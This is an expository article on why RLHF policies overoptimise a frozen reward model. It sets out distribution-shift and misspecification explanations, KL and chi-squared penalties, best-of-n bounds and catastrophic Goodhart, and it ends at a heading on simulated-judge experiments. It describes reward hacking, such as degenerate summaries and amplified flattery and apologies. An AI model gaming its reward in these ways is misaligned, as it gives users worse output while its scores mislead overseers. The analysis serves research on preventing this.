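# Out-of-distribution generation as a failure mode of reinforcement learning from human feedback

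## The failure and the explanation offered for it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers use it for qualities that no program can check. In mathematics and coding, they can often reward a model for passing an automatic test instead, but Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that such tests capture a narrow notion of quality that leaves out helpfulness, safety, tone and style. People cannot score every response a model writes during training, so a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements and supplies the scores. When training goes on long enough against a fixed reward model, the score keeps rising while the text stops improving and then gets worse. Researchers call this well-documented failure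 overoptimisation.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, gives an early example from models trained to summarise Reddit posts. One post came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics, and the human-written summary says this in one plain sentence. A model that the team had deliberately trained too hard began its summary "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with a profane plea for a change of "policy". It summarised a post about a broken fridge in much the same words, with the landlord "stubbornly" putting off the repair and the same misspelling of "postpones". The summaries still gave the rough gist of the posts, but the team's labellers did not approve of the writing, even though the reward model predicted that people would.

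### How the training works

Developers first make a starting model through supervised fine-tuning. They take a language model that has already learned to predict text and train it to imitate good responses to prompts. Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts as the prompts and the posters' own summaries as the responses, each 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one).

Next, developers fit the reward model. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a labeller picks the better one of each pair. The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the reward $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to prompt $x$. A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, connects these numbers to the labellers' choices:

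$$P(\text{labeller picks } y_1 \text{ over } y_2)=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two summaries have equal rewards, the labeller is equally likely to pick either. A summary that leads by one point is predicted to be picked about 73% of the time, and one that leads by three points about 95%. Fitting adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary; Stiennon and colleagues set theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Their public dataset holds 64,832 comparisons. These constrain the scores of the summaries they include, while the score of any other text depends on how the network happens to generalise.

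Reinforcement learning follows. The model in training, now called the policy, writes responses to prompts. The reward model scores each one, and an algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. The reward model normally stays frozen throughout, because new comparisons cost labellers' time and constant refitting costs computation. The score that it returns is the proxy reward, a stand-in for what people would say. Training does not maximise the proxy reward alone. The usual objective is

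$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

averaged over prompts, where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model. The KL divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy puts its weight on text that the starting model finds improbable. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The exact solution has a simple form: $\pi^*(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. In other words, ideal training takes the starting model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward, more steeply the smaller $\beta$ is.

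Lambert writes in *Regularization*, a chapter of his RLHF textbook, that most implementations as of 2026 use this KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for theirs. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a few stock responses, and it stops the policy from writing text too different from what the reward model saw in training. The second reason is a brief version of the standard explanation of overoptimisation. It assumes that text close to the starting model's is also close to the reward model's training data, because the penalty measures only distance from the starting model.

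### Two meanings of "out-of-distribution"

Papers on overoptimisation often describe the text a policy writes later in training as out-of-distribution, a term with two meanings. A response may be unlike those in the comparisons used to train the reward model, or it may be much less probable under the starting model than the text that model typically writes. If every response in the comparisons came from the starting model, the two properties nearly coincide. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) assume this setup in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

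In real projects, the reward model is often trained on text from sources besides the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues showed their labellers summaries from the supervised model they started with, the current policy, various baselines and Reddit users. A terse, slangy summary by a Reddit user can therefore be very unlikely under the supervised model and still resemble plenty of the text used to train the reward model.

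For the reverse case, suppose a team downloads a reward model trained only on comparisons of short English chat replies, and uses it to train a model whose supervised stage taught it to write long answers in Welsh. When training begins, the policy is still identical to the starting model, so the KL divergence is zero, but its answers are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Milder versions are easy to find. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) considers a reward model and policy built from different base models, and counts the difference between the two as a source of error in addition to any drift during training. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) also warns that preference data from outside the policy introduces a mismatch.

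The KL penalty depends on only one of these properties. It penalizes the policy for the slangy summary, which the reward model may be able to score accurately, but does not penalize it for the Welsh answer.

Neither property has a precise boundary. A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these numbers and divides each by their sum, so every token receives a probability above zero. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and therefore, as Ackermann and colleagues note, no response has probability zero for any prompt. (Some sampling settings discard unlikely tokens, but they don't change the probabilities the model assigns.) The supervised model could therefore have produced the gymnastics summary, though it was extremely unlikely to. The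 policy that wrote the summary had a KL divergence of about 250 from the supervised model, which means that, on a geometric average, it gave its own summaries about $10^{108}$ times the probability that the supervised model gave them.

Familiarity is also a matter of degree, because a policy will almost never reproduce a summary from a set of 65,000 comparisons word for word. Even if each token in a 48-token summary had a 50% chance of appearing, the whole summary would have a probability of about one in 280 trillion. A response can therefore be familiar only by resembling the training responses, and how close it comes depends on how one measures resemblance. The KL divergence of 250 shows that the gymnastics summary was rare under the starting model. The summary was very plausibly unfamiliar to the reward model too, but the KL divergence does not measure that.

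### The explanation as four claims

Ackermann and colleagues give the distribution-shift explanation in its clearest form. As training proceeds, the policy's responses cease to resemble those on which developers fitted the reward model; the reward model becomes inaccurate; the score goes on rising and the behaviour no longer matches what people want. Written out in full, this is a chain of four claims, each open to its own test:

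1. Training moves the policy towards responses that are unfamiliar to the reward model.
2. The reward model is less accurate on those responses than on familiar ones.
3. Its errors there include overestimates, and training reaches them.
4. The text that results is worse, as people judge it.

None of these follows from the one before. The most common evidence in papers that a policy has moved into unfamiliar text is a rising KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. If the comparisons came from many sources, a policy can move far from that model and still produce the kinds of text that labellers have seen.

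The reward model does not automatically lose accuracy on unfamiliar responses either, since neural networks do generalise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, defines the relevant measure, the reward-model generalisation gap, as the difference between how well the reward model predicts preferences between responses from its training distribution and how well it predicts preferences between the optimised policy's responses. However, Huang and colleagues observed that late in training a policy's responses to a prompt become similar and the reward model gives them nearly equal scores. Similar responses are hard for anyone to rank, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from harder pairs rather than unfamiliarity.

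A reward model's errors on unfamiliar text do damage when its scores are too high. If it scored all such text too low, training would steer the policy away from it. Liu and colleagues argue that even when a reward model is accurate on average over the comparisons it has seen, optimisation will concentrate on text whose scores are much too high. They define the error as true utility minus score and call the dangerous errors positive, but the error should be score minus utility for the argument to work. The algorithm learns from responses that the policy samples, so an overestimate does no harm until the policy drifts close enough to the overrated text to produce it.

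A response can be good even if the reward model overestimates it. Suppose people would rate the starting model's answers 5 out of 10 and the trained policy's 7, while the reward model's scores imply a 9. The proxy reward is misleading, but training has still improved the model. Overestimation can explain the actual failure only if the overestimated text is worse than what the policy wrote earlier. The gymnastics summary easily meets this condition. Finding out whether typical runs do requires experiments that track true quality or a stand-in for it called gold reward. In such experiments, gold reward first rises and then falls.

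### The rival explanation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu et al., 2024) names two prevailing explanations of overoptimisation. The first is that the reward model is not robust on out-of-distribution text. The second is that the reward model is misspecified, having learned spurious correlations that lead it to reward the wrong things. Under the second explanation, the policy does not need to produce unusual text for overoptimisation to occur, because the reward model already misjudges ordinary responses and training amplifies the error.

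The size of the amplification follows from the exact solution given earlier. Suppose one in five of the starting model's responses has some trait, such as a needless apology, that does not improve quality. Suppose also that the reward model gives those responses one extra point and scores all others alike, and that $\beta$ is 0.5. The tilt then multiplies the odds of an apology by $e^{2}$, about 7.4, and the share of apologetic responses rises from 20% to about 65%. The KL divergence is roughly half a nat, compared with 250 nats for the policy that wrote the gymnastics summary. The starting model regularly wrote responses of both kinds.

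In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study flattery, but their theorem holds for any trait. Under weak optimisation, a trait becomes more common if the starting model's responses that have it earn a higher average reward than those that don't. Under strong optimisation, the averages no longer determine whether the trait becomes more common, because a few rare responses with extreme rewards can outweigh all the rest. A reward model that looks sound on most of the starting model's text can therefore still push training in the wrong direction because of these rare responses, which are the most likely to be unfamiliar.

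The theorem also suggests how to tell the explanations apart. Researchers can sample responses from the starting model, before any reinforcement learning, and compare the reward model's scores with human judgments. (This assumes that such responses resemble the reward model's training data, which the Welsh example shows is worth checking.) If responses with the trait that got worse during training already score higher than others that people consider equally good, the error was present on familiar text and misspecification can account for the result. If the reward model scores the trait correctly there and goes wrong only on what the policy wrote later, distribution shift is the better explanation.

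Remedies should also help distinguish the two explanations. Keeping the policy close to familiar text ought to prevent the damage if unfamiliar text causes it, but can only limit the damage if the reward model overrates something common. Collecting new comparisons of the policy's own responses ought to repair a reward model that merely lacked data, but will not repair one that has correctly learned a bias in the labellers' choices, which Shapira and colleagues identify as the source of flattery.

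Lambert writes in *Over Optimization*, another chapter of his textbook, that it is an open research question which types of error produce these failures. He leans towards misspecification. He describes overfitting as a failure to carry over to new examples of the same task, whereas in overoptimisation the policy does improve on the proxy, but the proxy was never quite right.

The two explanations are compatible, and the strongest theoretical statement of distribution shift relies on misspecification. Ackermann and colleagues compare the reward model that best fits human judgement on the starting model's responses with the one that best fits it on the current policy's responses. Once the policy has moved, these generally differ, so the frozen reward model is the wrong one even if developers had unlimited comparisons. They differ only because no setting of the network reproduces human judgement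 exactly. If one did, unlimited comparisons would identify it, since the starting model gives every response some probability, and the reward model would then be right for any policy. Ackermann and colleagues therefore describe overoptimisation as covariate shift (a change in the inputs a model must handle) under model misspecification. With a finite set of comparisons, the shift can do harm even without misspecification, because responses missing from the data do not affect the fit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the misspecification "decision-dependent" because optimisation changes which responses the policy writes, and therefore where the reward model has to extrapolate.

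Huang and colleagues report a case that shows how hard it can be to separate the causes in a single run. During fitting, their reward model learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy then produced more and more apologies until training collapsed. The excessive reward for apologies came from the comparison data, as expected under misspecification. But a policy that apologises at every opportunity may soon write text unlike anything in those comparisons, and from then on its scores are also extrapolations.

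## What the mathematics predicts

A reward model may overrate a response because its training data contained nothing similar, or because it learned the wrong pattern from responses that were common in that data. Both errors affect training in the same way and can be analyzed with the same algebra, because the optimal policy depends only on each response's score and its probability under the starting model.

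### The tilted policy

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The KL-penalised objective then asks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$, adding up to one, that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

To handle the constraint, add a term $\eta\big(\sum_y\pi(y)-1\big)$, differentiate with respect to each $\pi(y)$ and set the result to zero:

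$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\eta=0.$$

The logarithm therefore equals $r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every response. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the constant has only one possible value, and the solution is the tilt given earlier, now with its normalising sum:

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z_\beta},\qquad Z_\beta=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

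The objective is concave, so this is the maximum and the only one. For any two responses $a$ and $b$, the sum $Z_\beta$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(a)}{\pi_\beta(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

A response that starts out a thousand times rarer than another must score $\beta\log 1000$ higher, about $6.9\beta$, to become equally common. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that is 0.69 of a point. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller would pick the higher-scored response only two times in three at that difference.

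The derivation assumes that training finds the best of all possible distributions under the objective. A network trained with PPO for a limited number of steps may stop well short of it, so the formula describes the distribution that the objective favors, which may differ from what a particular run produces.

The tilt can do harm only when the scores are wrong. In the economics paper *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) proves that if the reward equals true quality, the tilted policy is at least as likely as the starting model to clear any quality threshold, whatever the value of $\beta$.

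### A worked example with three responses

Gans also gives an example of such damage with three possible responses to a prompt. The starting model writes the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that the third response has in abundance. The scores are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst response scores highest, by 0.02.

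This reward model is good by the usual tests. It correctly ranks about 92% of pairs of different responses drawn from the starting model, because nearly all of these pairs compare the first response with the second. The correlation between proxy reward and true quality is 0.88.

Gans reports the true quality at the start and in the limit of very small $\beta$. The tilt formula gives the other figures:

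| $\beta$ | Share of first, second and third response | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 89%, 5%, 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 77%, 0%, 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 31%, 0%, 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| Towards 0 | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

The proxy reward rises all the way down the table as $\beta$ decreases. True quality also rises at first, because the policy drops the mediocre second response, and it peaks at 0.862 when $\beta$ is near 0.035. After that, the policy can gain proxy reward only by swapping the first response for the third. True quality falls below its starting value once $\beta$ drops under about 0.008, at a KL divergence of only 1.1 nats.

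The policy never produces a response that the starting model could not. The harmful response was rare at the start, and training made it common. Whether the reward model was trained on many examples of it depends on the size of the comparison set. Suppose the three responses stand for three kinds of response, and a team collects as many comparisons as Stiennon and colleagues published, 64,832, with both responses in each pair drawn from the starting model. About 2,570 of the pairs would include the third, harmful kind. A reward model that still overrated it after that many examples would be misspecified.

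If the third kind is instead one in a million, the odds are about seven to one that no comparison includes it, in which case its score is pure extrapolation. The optimal policy still ends up producing the third kind if that score is 0.64, but $\beta$ must fall to about 0.0015, rather than 0.006 as in the original example, before the third kind makes up half the output. The algebra is the same, but the KL divergence from the reference policy at that point rises from 1.6 nats to 6.6.

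### What a KL budget permits

Suppose the starting model's responses fall in some set with probability $p$, and a policy puts all its output in that set. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model is smallest when it multiplies the starting model's probability for each response in the set by $1/p$, which leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The log-ratio is then $\log(1/p)$ for every response the policy writes, so the minimum KL divergence is $\log(1/p)$.

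With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can therefore draw all its responses from a set that has probability $e^{-10}$ under the reference model, which is about 0.000045, or one response in 22,000. A comparison set of the size just mentioned, 130,000 responses, would contain about six from a set that rare, so the reward model would have been trained on only about six examples of the kind of text the policy writes.

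A policy that only occasionally visits a rare set pays far less. If it puts a fraction $\alpha$ of its output there, the minimum is

$$\alpha\log\frac{\alpha}{p}+(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1-\alpha}{1-p}.$$

A policy with a KL divergence of only 0.1 nats from the starting model can produce, in one response out of a hundred, text that the starting model writes once in six million responses. Someone reading a few dozen samples would probably not see any of it.

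A large KL divergence can also be harmless. If a policy opens every answer with a greeting that the starting model used once in a thousand answers, the greeting adds 6.9 nats and may not affect quality at all. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) note in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that some changes to a policy raise the KL divergence without changing the reward, while small, targeted changes can transform behaviour and add little KL divergence. They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare how much optimisation different methods do.

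Best-of-$n$ sampling is a different way of optimising against a reward model. It draws $n$ responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score, with no training at all. Its KL divergence has an exact formula. Replace each response's score by its rank among the starting model's responses, as a number $u$ between 0 and 1. Ranks of ordinary samples are spread evenly over that range, while the top rank among $n$ samples has density $nu^{n-1}$. That density is also the factor by which selection raises a response's probability, so

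$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This assumes that no two responses tie; ties can only lower the figure. The divergence is 0.64 nats for four samples, 5.9 for a thousand, and 10 for the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues used in their largest test. Selection also never makes a response more than $n$ times as probable as before, whereas the tilted policy has no such fixed limit.

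The ceiling doesn't prevent true quality from falling in Gans's example. Mean true quality rises to 0.84 with four samples but drops to 0.58 with fifty, because there is then a 64% chance that at least one sample is the harmful response, which is selected whenever it appears.

### When true quality has to fall

Call the true quality of a response $V$. As $\beta$ shrinks, $1/\beta$ grows, and differentiating the tilted average of $V$ gives

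$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[V]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(V,r).$$

True quality rises while better responses tend to score higher *among the responses that the policy currently writes*, and falls once that tendency reverses. The weak-optimisation half of Shapira and colleagues' theorem is this identity evaluated at the starting model. In the three-response example, the covariance is clearly positive at the start, reaches zero near $\beta=0.035$, and is negative after that.

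For the optimal policies, a curve that rises and then falls implies that the reward model, on balance, ranks the starting model's responses correctly and the later policy's responses incorrectly. I think this reversal accounts for much of the appeal of the distribution-shift explanation, but the identity doesn't explain why it happens. In the example, the cause was a fixed bias on a response that the starting model already wrote.

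Ordinary noise cannot produce such a reversal. Write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $X$ is the error. Gao and colleagues consider errors that are independent of quality. If $V$ and $X$ both follow normal distributions, then among responses with score $u$,

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=u]=\mathbb{E}[V]+\big(u-\mathbb{E}[V]-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

If quality and error have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of quality. The other half is error that happens to raise the score. The formula also holds approximately when the error is not normal but stays within narrow bounds. Gao and colleagues call this effect regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

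Applied to the tilted policy, the normal case gives a true gain of

$$\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}\;\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}}.$$

With both variances equal to one, 10 nats raise the proxy reward by 6.3 points and true quality by 3.2. The gap between the two widens forever, but true quality also keeps improving, so a widening gap is not evidence that a model is getting worse.

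True quality also cannot rise and then fall if error and quality are dependent but still jointly normal. Tilting a joint normal distribution shifts its averages and leaves the covariance unchanged, so true quality either rises throughout or falls throughout, depending on how error and quality are related. A rise followed by a fall requires the relationship between score and quality to differ between the responses that are common at the start and those that the policy reaches later.

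Gao and colleagues saw gold reward rise and then fall, so they reasoned that regressional Goodhart alone could not explain the results. They expected most of the decline to come from "extremal Goodhart", in which the policy leaves the reward model's training distribution and the link between score and quality weakens. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy may then produce answers so long that extra words no longer help.

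They expected this, but their scores could not confirm it. In the same passage, they also describe the failure as a proxy that omits relevant features, which is misspecification.

### Errors with heavy tails

Independent errors can still ruin training if extreme ones are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$ with $a > 0$. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the starting model's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target, however high, and any KL allowance, however small, some policy within the allowance has an average proxy reward above the target.

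The proof constructs such a policy by raising the original policy's probability of scoring above a very high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, while keeping relative probabilities the same among outputs on each side of the threshold. The average reward rises by roughly $c$ or more. The KL divergence from the original policy is about $(c/t)\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the original probability of scoring above $t$. Under a heavy tail, $\log(1/p)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence approaches zero as $t$ increases.

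For example, suppose that scores above $t$ have probability $1/t^3$ under the starting model. A policy that scores above 10,000 once in a thousand responses gains at least 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats from the starting model. If the probability is instead $e^{-t}$, a light tail, scoring above 10,000 equally often requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

If true quality itself has a light tail, a policy that close to the starting model has almost the same average quality as the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart: unlimited proxy reward, and true quality no better than before training. None of this requires the error to be independent of quality. It does require scores that can grow without limit, and a reward with an upper bound rules it out. (Bounding the reward has its own cost where real stakes are heavy-tailed. A trading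 program whose reward stops at some maximum has no reason to care about losses or gains beyond it.)

This failure differs from the one in the gymnastics summaries, where the writing became worse than the starting model's. It is also only a possibility, because the theorem establishes that such policies exist but, as Kwa and colleagues point out, training might never find them. The tilted policy can't be used to predict what training will find, since $Z_\beta$ is infinite under a heavy tail and the objective has no maximum.

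They also prove a reassuring counterpart. If quality and error are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then the true quality of the optimal policy grows without bound as $\beta$ goes to zero. Independence matters a great deal in that result. They describe a reward model that is unbiased at every level of quality, with large errors on middling responses and none on very good or very bad ones. Anyone who selects for ever-higher scores ends up choosing among middling responses with lucky errors. In their numbers, quality has a standard deviation of one and "middling" means within one of the average, so selection cannot end up more than one standard deviation above average, however hard it pushes. (The paper gives the limit as zero. Direct calculation gives one, the top of the middling band, and the point survives.)

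To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts sampled from the chat model Llama 7B-chat, each beginning with five random tokens. The rewards looked roughly normally distributed in two of the three tests. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

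Random samples rarely include extremes, so the team also ran a search that swaps tokens to raise Starling's score. The best sequence it found scored only about two points above Llama's average, and Llama would have produced it with probability around $e^{-1340}$. A policy that wrote it one time in a hundred would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13 nats, for an average gain of less than 0.03. These reward models therefore do not seem to allow high reward at little KL divergence, as the theorem requires. However, the search covered a tiny part of the space, and the team measured rewards, so the errors can only be inferred.

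If the errors have light tails and overoptimisation happens anyway, the most likely explanation is that the independence assumption is false. Kwa and colleagues draw this conclusion about the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. They suggest that text with a high error also tends to have features that people dislike. They add that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open ones.

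### A reward model that cannot represent the truth

Why should errors depend on quality in a way that changes as the policy moves? The covariate-shift argument of Ackermann and colleagues, which assumes that the network cannot represent human judgement exactly, offers one mechanism. In symbols, let $L_i(\theta)$ be the average loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on pairs of responses from the current policy $\pi_i$. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the best parameters for pairs from the starting model, which unlimited comparisons would find, and $\theta^*$ the best ones for pairs from $\pi_i$. By definition,

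$$L_i(\theta^\circ)\ge L_i(\theta^*),$$

and in general the two sides are equal only at the first update. The direction in which the policy moves next depends on the reward model, so that direction is generally wrong too, and even unlimited training may not reach the best policy.

For example, suppose answer quality improves up to 100 words and declines after that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line to length. Nearly all the starting model's answers are between 40 and 80 words long, so the best line slopes upwards. More comparisons from the same source would make the estimate of the slope more precise, but would never turn it downwards. Once the policy writes 150-word answers, the best line for those answers slopes downwards, but the frozen reward model still rewards length.

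Ackermann and colleagues do not show how much the loss rises, or that the errors favour bad text. The inequality would also hold if the frozen reward model's errors cancelled out.

In principle the old comparisons contain enough information for a better fit. The starting model gives every response some probability, so one can reweight each comparison by how much more likely the current policy is to produce that pair. Ackermann and colleagues prove that the excess loss of a reward model fitted this way is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

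$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $W$ the largest weight, $C$ a cap on the loss for any one comparison, and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ a measure of the network's flexibility that shrinks as $N$ grows. The bound does go to zero with enough data. But each weight is a product of two probability ratios, one for each response in the pair, and at a KL divergence of 10 nats at least one response has a ratio of $e^{10}$ or more. $W$ is then at least $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million. To make the second term small, $N$ has to be large compared with $W^2$, which is more than $10^{17}$ comparisons. In their own experiments they flatten the weights until they are almost equal. For text this rare, a probability above zero is of little practical help.

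### Coverage

Another group of results makes no attempt to say what kind of error a reward model has. It asks how much harm an error of a given average size could do. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume only that true and proxy rewards lie between zero and some maximum $R$, and that the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's responses is $\varepsilon^2$. The harm then depends on coverage, meaning how well the starting model's probabilities match those of another policy. They measure it by

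$$C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

The coefficient is 1 when the two agree and grows as coverage gets worse. If a policy confines itself to a set of probability $p$ in the cheapest way, it is $1/p$. A standard inequality (Cauchy-Schwarz) then limits the average error on whatever the policy writes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[|\text{error}|\big]\le\sqrt{C^\pi\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

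$C^\pi$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, so for a policy that uses its full KL budget of 10 nats, it is at least 22,000 and its square root is at least 148. A reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.01 on the starting model's text, on a scale from 0 to 1, would be far more accurate than any real one is likely to be. The inequality would still allow it an average error of 1.48 on the policy's text. That is more than the whole scale, so the inequality guarantees nothing about the reward model's accuracy there.

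Huang and colleagues prove that no method of choosing responses can always avoid this problem. For any method, there is some combination of starting model, true reward and proxy for which it falls short of a good comparison policy by at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, where $C$ is an upper limit on that policy's coverage coefficient.

For best-of-$n$ sampling they can say more. Up to constant factors, the shortfall is at most

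$$\frac{R\,C\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The first term falls as $n$ increases, because more samples are more likely to include a good response. The second term grows, because more samples also include more of the rare responses that the reward model may badly misjudge. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the second term is 0.1 for 100 samples and 1 for 10,000. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the shortfall grows at this rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

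In these cases the errors are on responses with low probability under the starting model, so they barely affect an average over its samples. An error of one point on one response in ten thousand, with no other errors, gives a root-mean-square error of only 0.01. The theorems show that such a reward model would fail, but not whether real reward models have their errors on such responses.

### Pessimism

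The theoretical remedy for poor coverage is pessimism, which means lowering a response's score according to how uncertain that score is. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show why this helps even when the reward model can represent the true reward exactly. They assume that labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response, so only the weights need estimating. Standard fitting then recovers the weights accurately in the directions in which the compared responses differed, but the estimate can be far off in other directions.

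A policy that maximises the fitted reward selects for such mistakes. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which this policy loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many comparisons the developers collect. In a simpler case, labellers compare one response only once and it happens to win. The fit that makes this outcome most probable gives that response as large a lead as the model permits, so the policy always chooses it. More comparisons of other responses do not correct the mistake. Ackermann and colleagues' result holds even with unlimited data but requires a reward model of limited capacity. Here the policy chooses overrated text because the data are uneven, even though the reward model has sufficient capacity.

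Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method keeps every set of weights that is reasonably consistent with the comparisons, and scores each policy using the weights that give it the lowest reward. This is equivalent to subtracting from the estimated reward a penalty that grows with the distance between the policy's typical features and those the comparisons cover. The penalty in effect measures how far out of distribution the policy is for the reward model. In the four-response problem, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is here the number of comparisons. The general guarantee requires the data to cover the features of a good policy, but not of every policy.

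The set of plausible weights is hard to compute for a full neural network. The usual substitute is a penalty that keeps the policy near the original model. If the comparisons came from that model, the penalty also keeps the policy within the coverage of the data. Zhu and colleagues present their analysis as a rationale for this penalty.

Huang and colleagues find the KL penalty wanting for another reason. They replace it with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared deviation of $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ from 1 and so punishes large ratios much more severely. The optimal policy becomes

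$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\max\left\{0,\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right\},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. A response's probability now rises in a straight line with its score, where the KL penalty lets it rise exponentially. In the three-response example at $\beta=0.005$, this policy writes the harmful response 12% of the time instead of 69%, and true quality is 0.84 instead of 0.55. The two penalties are on different scales, so equal values of $\beta$ are not a fair contest. Below $\beta=0.0004$ this policy, too, writes nothing but the harmful response.

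For a fixed $\beta$, a pessimistic sampling method based on the formula has a proven limit on its shortfall, however many samples it draws. On grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-$n$ sampling rose and then fell as $n$ grew, while that of the pessimistic method held steady. To get the best guarantee, a developer has to set $\beta$ near $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, which requires knowing how wrong the reward model is ($\varepsilon$) and how well the starting model covers good responses ($C$).

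## Experiments with a simulated human judge

Theory shows which errors in a reward model would make true quality fall, but only experiments can show whether real reward models have them. These experiments must measure true quality throughout training. Doing this with human labels is expensive because the differences in quality are small, so each estimate takes many labels, and fitting a curve takes many estimates. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model in place of human labellers. They defined true quality as this model's score, called the gold score, and a computer can produce as many gold scores as the experiment needs.

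### The design

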